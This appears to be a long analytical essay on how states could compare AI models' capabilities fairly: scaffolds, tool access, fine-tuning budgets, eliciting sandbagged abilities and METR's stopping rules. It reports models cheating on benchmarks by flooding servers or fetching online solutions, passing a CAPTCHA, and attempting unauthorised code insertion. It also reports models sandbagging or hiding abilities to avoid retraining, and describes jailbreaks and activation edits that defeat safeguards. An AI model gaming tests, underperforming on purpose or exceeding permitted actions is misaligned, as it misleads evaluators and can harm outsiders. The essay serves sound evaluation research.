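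A much larger experiment found that two common scaffolds made almost no difference, though it measured safety rather than capability. Gringras (*Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks. The models answered directly or through one of three scaffolds. ReAct and a scaffold with a second agent as critic each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered as equivalent to no effect. The third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and sends each to the model in a separate call, lowered scores by 7.3 points, apparently because the parts usually left out the multiple-choice options.

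The averages also hid opposite effects. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The null results are probably weak evidence about long technical tasks, because most of the questions were multiple choice and models in the ReAct condition used a tool in only about a quarter of their answers.

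METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests the common suspicion that commercial coding agents do better on long tasks than an evaluator's own scaffolds. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions, rates them and executes the best. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the results, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

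METR looked for technical faults in runs where the commercial product had done much worse, and re-scored some correct answers that its software had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. It also gave Opus in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the time horizon. One likely explanation for the null result is that companies build these products for people who check in as the work proceeds. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering more help, though no user was there to reply. But METR described its adaptation of the two products as rough, and it didn't define how small a difference would count as equivalence, so its null result is weaker than Gringras's.

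Part of any score difference between scaffolds is due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured that part by repeating tests with nothing changed. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the scaffold altered 13% of outcomes at the median, the same as repeating the test. Changing the model altered 26%. On a set of 445 repairs, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

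There were exceptions in both directions. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. On the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks detects a real 13-point difference only about half the time. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used just 15 tasks per pairing. In that trial, ReAct scored lowest of four scaffolds with all three models, by up to four tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

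### A common scaffold or each side's own

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept only two kinds of comparison between models. Testers either run every model in one specified scaffold, or vary the scaffold systematically and report how much of the difference it explains. They concede that a common scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others. To see why this matters, write the score of model $M$ in scaffold $h$ as

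$$S(M,h)=a_M+b_h+i_{M,h}$$

where $a_M$ depends on the model, $b_h$ on the scaffold, and $i_{M,h}$ on how well the two fit together. If two states use the same scaffold, the gap between their models is

$$S(M_1,h)-S(M_2,h)=(a_{M_1}-a_{M_2})+(i_{M_1,h}-i_{M_2,h})$$

The scaffold's general effect cancels out, but the difference in fit does not. In October 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, showed that fit alone can reverse a ranking. These are the tasks each model solved out of 63 on Terminal-Bench 4:

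| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

Claude leads by five tasks if both sides agree on OpenHands and trails by 19 if they agree on PI. GPT leads by four if each model uses its developer's own scaffold, and by two if each uses its best scaffold. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so the small leads could easily be chance. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks with PI than with OpenHands, and that drop probably isn't chance. A rerun that changed 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's tests, would alter about eight of the 63 outcomes, and some of those changes would cancel out.

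Zhang and colleagues also propose dividing the variation in scores among the three terms of the equation. For the four shared scaffolds in the table, this assigns about two fifths of the variation to the model, an eighth to the scaffold and nearly half to the fit, though some of the fit's share is noise because the scores come from single runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across eight models and four scaffolds, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. This seems to contradict the large share for fit, but the paper's regression has no term for fit, so a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another looks neutral.

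The main argument for letting each developer use its own scaffold is that the scores should come closer to the model's ceiling. A critic of METR argues in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than Claude Code or Codex, and that METR should publish scores from both kinds of scaffold. The evidence that models perform better in their developers' scaffolds is mixed. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that developers' published SWE-bench scores are roughly 2 to 7 points above their models' scores in common scaffolds, although model versions and settings differ. METR's comparison found no such advantage. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT.

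A score from the developer's scaffold is therefore also a lower bound. The highest score across several scaffolds, including the developer's, is a better estimate of the model's maximum capability. Taking the maximum of several noisy scores exaggerates the result, so testers should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and score the model with it on another. *Harness-Bench* does this to estimate the gain from choosing a scaffold for each model.

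If a state tests a model with its own scaffold, the score depends on the skill of the engineers who built the scaffold as well as the quality of the model. This matters a great deal to a government that wants to know whether it is behind in training models, because a rival can rewrite a scaffold much faster than it can train a new model. A government worried about an attack has little reason to separate the two, since the attacker would use both.

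Scaffolds can also be secret. Claude Code is a closed product, and Liu and Han's records did not include the text of its fixed instructions and tool descriptions, so they had to infer its length, about 16,600 tokens per call. A state would presumably guard its cyber agency's scaffold more closely than a company guards a commercial one. An undisclosed scaffold could contain anything, including answers to the test questions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that an official scaffold for one benchmark loaded worked examples that overlapped with the test questions. DebugML's *Agentic safety testing* reports that an automated audit found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

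A common scaffold that both states can read is the better basis for comparing two models, provided that they also try at least one alternative to see whether the ranking holds. For estimating the most a model can do, each state's own best scaffold is more informative, even if the other state never sees the code.

### Which tools the model gets

A command line lets the model type instructions to a computer, and it may be the only tool a model needs for software work. Scores with mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code differed by 0.2 points on the 445 repairs, averaged over four models. When Liu and Han removed either the command line or the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 still scored within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard repairs.

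Small differences in how the command line works can matter more than whether the model has extra tools. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, started an image editor in a way that left the editor waiting for input forever. PI's command line has no default time limit, so the model received no further output and failed when its 40 minutes ran out. Under openJiuwen, the same mistake caused a timeout after 300 seconds, and the model found the cause and completed the task. Across two benchmarks, 34 PI runs ended while waiting for a command that never returned.

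A model that can run code can test its own work, but it can also use code to pass an evaluation without doing the intended task. On CVE-Bench, models must exploit a specified software vulnerability to produce an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead flooded a server with random data until the server failed, and the scoring program counted this as a success. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of the benchmark succeeded through such shortcuts.

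Internet access can inflate a score more directly. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions, and players have posted solutions to many of them online. When CAISI searched its old test records, it found three runs in which GPT-5 had solved a task by looking up the solution online, and one in which o3 had. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted what it found. It did this from the command line, so leaving a web browser off the tool list does not keep a model offline.

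Hamin and Edelman estimate that such searches solved at least 0.3% of Cybench runs, which would hardly change an average across models. The effect on a single model's score can be larger, since each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points when testers run it once. CAISI found no such solutions from the other models it checked, including DeepSeek's R1, so the inflation was confined to two of the more capable American models.

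Liu and Han found the same problem on a much larger scale, and this time the Chinese models benefited. In early tests with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 312 of 439 runs, and Claude models in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the repair passed 96% of the time, and those that never used the network passed 71% of the time. Liu and Han discarded all these results. A fixed discount could not correct for internet access, because its effect varies too much between models.

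Keeping models offline also makes tests less realistic, because people who do this work use the internet. In CAISI's tests, models used the internet mostly to install software, and on cyber tasks some also consulted documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore keeps coding tests fully offline but allows software installation and a list of approved sites in cyber tests. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* instead requires a full record of every successful run and gives no credit for solutions found online. Open access can also endanger outsiders. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that in AISI tests with unrestricted internet and disabled safeguards, models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source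 project.

Specialist software is harder to standardise because each field has its own. An offline model can use only what testers install beforehand or provide from a local copy, as Liu and Han did with software packages. They still had to install a program that OpenCode normally downloads on first use before its search tools would work. Removing tools can also improve results. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which cutting a model's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

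Several agents working together can divide a task or check each other's work. After Starace excluded failed runs, the three Claude models scored 19 to 28 points higher on the harder GAIA questions with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct, though the different tools may again explain part of this. The gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were 6 and 2 points, small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one code-search agent reversed the order of two models on SWE-bench Pro. Extra agents also complicate the budget. In Liu and Han's tests, the 300-step limit covered only the main conversation, not any steps by helper agents.

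### What a standard would have to fix

A standard that has both sides use OpenHands would have to name the exact version, because developers of popular scaffolds publish more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. New releases may not improve the score much. In the same research, a year-old version of Claude Code performed within one task of the current one. But other work they cite found that 35 successive releases of one scaffold nearly doubled its token use without a significant gain. Under a fixed token budget, the extra token use could lower the score.

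The tool list should include the limits on each tool, such as how long a command may run and how much of its output the model sees. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives at the start) needs to appear in full, because OpenCode chooses its prompt by the model's name and may therefore give two models different instructions. Messages that the scaffold sends later should also appear in full. Li and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. In two scaffolds the attempt ended there. A third automatically told the model to keep working, and after the second of these messages the model installed speech-recognition software, passed the audio version of the check and finished the task.

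The standard's rule on context management must specify how large the record may grow, what happens when it is full, and how long each response can be. Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, and 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B ended because the record no longer fitted. Li and colleagues raised OpenHands' response limit from 16,000 tokens to 128,000 for their tests. The same rule should cover time limits. In *Benchmarks as Software*, moving OpenAI models from Codex to another scaffold lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and a larger budget per task closed the gap.

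Network rules should list the permitted sites, and testers should enforce the rules with technical controls, as Liu and Han did once they found that instructions in the prompt were not enough. Testers also need to publish these rules. CAISI had to read other evaluators' transcripts to discover that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access while it was running the benchmark with access.

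The number of submissions needs a careful definition, because two states could both declare a score from three attempts and have run quite different tests. In Inspect, "three attempts" means the model may submit up to three answers in one run and is told each time an answer is wrong. In Starace's study, it means three separate runs with nothing carried over between them.

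## Fine-tuning budgets and abilities a model does not show

Unlike token budgets, scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and it can bring out abilities that prompts miss. A model may fail a test it could pass because its developer trained it to refuse the request, because the format is unfamiliar, or because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can address refusals by testing a version of the model that does not refuse, and an unfamiliar format by giving the model a little training on it. Overcoming sandbagging may require training the model on the tested task itself.

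### Refusals and the version that gets scored

Safeguards can hide an ability completely. In August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it was about to release, on long-form questions about biological threats. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model beat the expert baseline of about 20% after fine-tuning.

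Testers who have the developer's help can ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. If the model is open-weight, testers can train one themselves. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward, and rewarded the model for complying. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

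That result does not always hold. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models to stop refusing, and the models' scores on most other tasks dropped significantly. Testers should check that a model trained not to refuse still does well on harmless tasks before relying on its score.

Evaluators can easily mix versions of a model. Wallace and colleagues, for example, scored a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on biology and the ordinary version on cyber tasks, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. When other models refused, they used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and repeated sampling to get around the refusals. Each choice was reasonable, but two governments that made such choices separately and did not report them could not compare their scores. A standard therefore has to name the version tested. The public version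 shows what an ordinary user could do, but a state's own intelligence service would presumably have one that doesn't refuse. METR treats refusals as spurious failures, meaning failures caused by an easily fixed fault rather than a limit of the model.

According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, helpful-only training removes a model's reluctance only if that reluctance shows up during the training. A general aversion to causing harm probably would show up, so including a few dangerous tasks in the training data should be enough to remove it. A model that sandbagged only on a handful of important tests could still do so after the same training.

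### Tasks in an unfamiliar form

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, measured how much of a score comes from practice with the format. They compared a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher, but the gap almost disappeared when Wang and Heckel gave every model the same short training before the test.

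The researchers first trained the model on a single question with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answer key, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. Because training on test questions could have inflated the scores, they also trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly identical.

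Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples was less stable. When one model was fine-tuned separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on the same benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Two states that agreed only to use 1,000 training examples could therefore still get very different scores for the same model.

These were small models, and developers now give their leading models so much further training that common formats are unlikely to lower their scores. The effect is more plausible on specialised tests. On a clinical benchmark with an unusual format, Wang and Heckel found that base models scored low at first but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same kind of training. A government's secret test of military planning could use a format just as unfamiliar to a rival's model.

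### Models trained to hide an ability

Sandbagging is hard to study because nobody knows how well the model could really do. Researchers get around this with "password-locked" models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password reveals the full score, so researchers can calculate how much of the hidden ability a method recovers:

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{elicited}}-S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}}-S_{\text{locked}}}$$

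An $R$ of 100% means that the method did as well as the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered a hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, added models hardened against such methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the benchmark study found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

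Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could identify sandbagging models without being told which they were. One team prepared five models for a trial round and five for the main round, with two sandbagging and three honest models in each. A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers. In the main round, it first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. It was confident that only one model was fit for release, and that model was a sandbagger.

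Prompting misled the testers because honest models also improved, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. The unrelated prompts they tried included Bible verses. The testers then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They classified two of five models correctly, which was still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Yet fine-tuning was very effective at eliciting hidden abilities. After training on one correct demonstration of the tested task, written by a stronger model, every sandbagging model scored at least as high as it did with its password. One of them, Oak, sandbagged only on a set of cyber challenges. Training it on other benchmarks did not improve its score on these challenges, and the testers ran out of time before they could train it on the challenges themselves. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by 35 points.

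The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so a gain of 35 points gives an $R$ of about 270%. Most of that gain came from something other than removing the lock. The method also overstates the gains, because the testers kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation. Honest models improved as well. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and so did the trusted comparison model on a set of reasoning tasks.

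Such gains on honest models matter less for a declared score than they did in the game, because a state that wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score, whatever kept the first one low. But if a government fine-tunes a rival's model and the score jumps, the jump alone does not show that the rival cheated.

### Recovering an ability with less training

Le and colleagues recovered hidden abilities without changing any parameters. As a model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers recorded activations while a model was answering honestly and while it was sandbagging, and took the average difference as a direction $v$. At a few chosen layers they then replaced each activation $h$ with

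$$h-(h^{\top}v)\,v+t^{*}v$$

The term $h^{\top}v$ is the activation's current position along the direction, and $t^{*}$ is its position when the model is honest. The edit changes that position and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90 to 103% for fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough to find the direction.

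Those figures depend on having honest answers to learn from, which the experiments obtained by using the password. Without it, the method recovered only about 28% of hidden hazardous knowledge. A direction learned from models that had been told to underperform also recovered almost nothing from models trained to do so. An evaluator facing an uncooperative developer would not have the password or know for certain how the developer had made the model underperform.

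The method failed on models hardened with "circuit-breaking", which disrupts their internal activity while they are locked. Recovery was −11%, compared with at most 19% from fine-tuning. On a hardened model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the edit seemed to recover 89% when the model only had to pick a letter, but much of the text the model wrote was incoherent. Counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35%.

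In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (small units that pass information between parts of a text) whose links to related heads weaken most when a model sandbags. They trained only a few parameters at those heads, using a small number of correct demonstrations. The table gives accuracy on two password-locked versions of a Mistral model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters.

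| Method | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Random noise added to the parameters | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Training at selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

In the first row, plain prompting did at least as well as any training method, to within a fraction of a point. For a standard, this result is more useful than the one Niyigaba and colleagues emphasise, which is their lead over the other training methods. Full fine-tuning did badly here but almost perfectly in Le and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from a general-knowledge benchmark, while the locked models came from Hofstätter and colleagues, who had used questions on hazardous knowledge. Whatever the cause, a rule that required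 only fine-tuning could produce a lower score than five examples in a prompt. Testers should try both fine-tuning and prompting, and choose between them on a development set.

### How far the artificial cases carry over

Researchers built these models to underperform, and a simple switch turns the behaviour off. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to elicit abilities from such models than from ones that sandbag because of their own goals. A model that understood its situation might perform well in training to avoid being changed by it, then underperform elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it might avoid good strategies so consistently that there would be none to reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research adds that experiments can only confirm the recovery of abilities that researchers already know how to elicit. Nobody could build a test for an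 ability that every known method missed.

Real cases may be easier in one respect than cases where models were trained directly to sandbag. Those models need not reason about sandbagging, but a model that had to work out when and how to underperform might do so in text that evaluators can read.

The most relevant threat to declared scores is a developer that deliberately makes its own model sandbag. Taylor and colleagues list training models directly to sandbag as a limitation of their game, but note that it does represent a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. Their results suggest that a foreign tester without permission to fine-tune would probably miss such sandbagging. The encouraging results on fine-tuning are weaker evidence, since both sandbagging models in the main round derived from one Llama model and only one team tested them.

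### What a serious effort looks like

OpenAI's gpt-oss study shows how a well-resourced laboratory tried to make a model as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure compute budget in dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch. That figure is the attacker's assumed budget, not what OpenAI spent. The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, with the same software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

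For biology, the researchers combined public and internal datasets with synthetic exercises and trained the model to browse the web as it worked. Scores rose substantially on many tests. Most of the improvement came from browsing and from the model no longer refusing, and some came from greater skill. The model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and even with exercises aimed at this, it stayed below the expert baseline. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests.

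The cyber training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers used performance on Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final score. The gain on that set was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger internal model. Neither that nor having the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four points.

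Wallace and colleagues argue that cyber training had little left to fix. The original model never refused these tasks. The trained model did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and the browser helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which OpenAI's earlier training had already addressed extensively. The gain from fine-tuning therefore depends on what the developer has already done, so a standard can't assume a fixed gain.

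The study is also more than a year old, so it does not show that cyber fine-tuning adds little to current models. The researchers list reasons they may have fallen short even then: they used small datasets and simple scaffolds, had no examples of previously unknown real-world vulnerabilities, and did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" capability, its threshold for serious risk, in biology and chemistry or in cyber.

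OpenAI did not fine-tune the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models it compared with gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. The understatement barely weakened OpenAI's argument, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous. A government that fine-tuned its rival's model but only prompted its own would likewise exaggerate the rival's relative strength.

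*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was limited public evidence it had done so. The post is undated, and practice may have changed since.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The main objection to fine-tuning before a test is that enough of it teaches the model something new, so the score no longer describes the model that the state declared. For example, one test in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against a program that always plays the same way. After training on a single winning game, most models won or drew nearly every time, because they could repeat the moves.

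The training method doesn't show whether fine-tuning drew out an ability the model already had or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning held close to the original model may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Higher accuracy doesn't show which occurred either, since accuracy can rise in both cases.

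Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs in training:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. Better predictions require fewer bits. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits for new questions after training. The sum adds up the difference between $\ell$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ at each training step.

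If a model is trained on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, it needs 2 bits per answer while it is guessing and might need 0.2 after training. If the number of bits drops to 0.2 after two examples, the total excess above that level is 2 × 1.8, or 3.6 bits. If it falls steadily over all 100, the excess is about 90 bits. The final accuracy could be the same, but the first model probably had the ability already and the second had to learn it.

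In experiments reported in *Bits That Count*, revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

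These findings support a cap on the amount of training data, the number of trained parameters, or both. A model that improves greatly under a tight cap was probably already close to having the ability. There is no natural level at which to set the cap, though. Donoway and colleagues note that learning a format also produces a quick early gain, and the tic-tac-toe models needed only one example to learn their trick.

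Keeping training tasks separate from test tasks deals with such tricks, since a memorised game is useless against a different opponent. But it can also leave sandbagging in place. Redwood Research describes a developer who splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task and that task is in the test set, training does not affect the behaviour, as was the case with Oak. Training tasks closer to the test are more likely to remove sandbagging, but also more likely to teach the answers. A reasonable compromise is to draw both sets from the same narrow type of task, with no shared questions or solutions.

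Testers can also give a comparison model the same training. If model $M$ gains $\Delta_M$ and the comparison model gains $\Delta_R$, the difference $\Delta_M-\Delta_R$ roughly estimates how much of the gain was particular to $M$. Wang and Heckel found that models that had learned from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead after equal training, so equal training does not erase every difference. The estimate is rough because models respond differently to the same training. In the auditing game, some honest models would still have looked suspicious next to the comparison model.

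As with scaffolds, how much the objection matters depends on what the score is for. Teaching the model spoils a comparison of who trains better models, but an attacker cares only how hard an ability is to get. Donoway and colleagues observe that people with little data and compute may be able to bring out a latent ability, while an ability the model lacks presents a higher barrier. A state could report two scores, one after training on a handful of examples and another after a full training effort.

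### What a fine-tuning budget has to list

The auditing game and the OpenAI study sit near opposite ends of the range.

| | Auditing game, second phase | OpenAI's cyber training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1 per task (up to 16 allowed) | 264 challenges |
| Source | Correct solutions from a stronger model | Past competitions |
| Method | Supervised fine-tuning | Mainly reinforcement learning |
| Limit on effort | 80 person-hours for five models | Modelled on an attacker with a seven-figure compute budget |
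| Final score taken on | The same benchmark | Professional-level challenges kept out of training |

The number of examples is nearly meaningless on its own, since Wang and Heckel's four sources showed a 16-point spread. The budget should also specify the source, who or what wrote the solutions, and how closely the examples resemble the test. Solutions from a stronger model are convenient, but a state testing its own best model may not have a stronger one. Training a model to copy human solutions could make it lose a strategy that suits it. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on one research benchmark checked their score about eight times as often as people did.

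Reinforcement learning avoids that problem, because the model learns from its own attempts. Testers need only a way to judge those attempts, but without one the method is of little use. If testers use it, the budget should list the practice tasks, the reward rule and the number of attempts. Taylor and colleagues suggest the method for reasoning models, whose thinking another model's demonstrations might disrupt, and for open-ended work where nobody can write a perfect answer.

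States should report training compute separately from inference compute, since a state could otherwise shift effort from one to the other unnoticed. The training entry should include failed runs and trial settings as well as the run that produced the score, and should list the tasks the testers used to choose among them.

Staff time is easy to leave out of a fine-tuning budget, but it decided part of the auditing game. The testers had a method that would have exposed Oak and permission to use it, but their 80 hours ended before they had set up training for tasks that involve tools.

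## When testers may stop: the rules evaluators use now

The testers who failed to expose Oak stopped because their 80 hours ran out. A deadline is the simplest stopping rule, but reaching it is no evidence that the score is near the model's ceiling. In 2024, METR proposed a more informative rule in its guidelines on how hard testers should try, which failures they should repair, and what they should be able to declare at the end.

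METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without making testers do all of that work. It therefore asked them to make a basic effort, study the remaining failures, and discount those that a little more work would remove.

### METR's procedure

Testers begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model at least enough for it to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They also give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason before it acts, use a command line, and manage tasks too long for its context window. Testers with several versions of the model or scaffold should use the one that performs best, or explain why they expect their choice to do best.

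They then run the model on the development set and sort its failures into three types, which METR treats differently.

| Failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix every one | Fix, or count as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt to fix | Leave as a failure |
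| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that also works on other tasks, or decide to correct such cases by hand | Leave as a failure, or correct if the testers chose to |

Testers may stop once they have fixed every spurious failure on the development set and addressed all the major types of failure there. If new types keep appearing after testers fix the top five causes, addressing those five is enough. A real failure counts as addressed if testers have tried to fix it, even if they did not succeed.

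Testers then move to the test set, where they read every run that fell short of the best possible score and record why the model failed. An outside reviewer can then check the transcripts. If a failure is spurious, testers can fix the fault and rerun the task, correct the error by hand and let the model continue from there, or count the run as a success. A real or trade-off failure may stand if it did not appear on the development set, if testers tried to fix it there without lasting success, or if it remained after they had addressed the top five causes of failure.

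METR also lists warning signs. If scores are much higher on the development set than on the test set, the testers may have tuned their methods too closely to the tasks they practised on. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and some success on very hard tasks may be lucky guessing. METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model too.

Finally, the testers write a report and declare that, as far as they know, no easy change would make the model do far better. METR clarifies in a footnote that the testers vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. They need not rule out that another team might find one within a week by trying 100 strategies. Ideally, a second team later tries to beat the score.

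METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types of failure were natural categories.

### How two honest testers could disagree

Two teams could follow METR's procedure faithfully and still report very different scores, because it leaves room for judgement. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 test tasks, and both teams agree that 10 of its failures are spurious, 12 are trade-offs and 18 are real. One team counts the spurious failures as successes, corrects the trade-offs by hand and counts those as successes too, so it reports 82. The other team fixes the faults behind the spurious failures and reruns those 10 tasks, of which the model solves five. It had already tried to fix trade-offs on the development set, so it counts the 12 that remain in the test set as failures and reports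 65.

Teams would probably disagree more about which failures are of which type. Spurious failures are the easiest to agree on, because METR gives fairly concrete signs of them. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, always assuming that tasks are easier than they are is a spurious failure, while misjudging how many tokens a method will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is a real limitation.

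METR's "top five" rule, which lets the remaining failures stand once testers have addressed the five biggest causes, is much looser because the number of causes depends on how testers group the failures. If a model fails 40 tasks, one team might sort the failures into five broad groups and have to work on all of them. Another might find 20 narrow causes with two failures each, address five, and leave 30 failures unaddressed. A reviewer would have trouble objecting, because the second team also followed the rule.

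In its guidelines, METR also assumes that the developer wants a low score to show that its model is safe. It therefore warns that discretion over reruns "should not be used to decrease the total score" and makes successes hard to discard. Testers may alter and rerun a task that looks too easy only if they find a clear bug or if a new test with people shows that it is significantly easier than first measured. But a government might want a high score to look strong, and it could stay within METR's rules while counting every doubtful failure as a success. Reporting the scores from both before and after repairs would reveal this.

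### Limits on money, repeats and time

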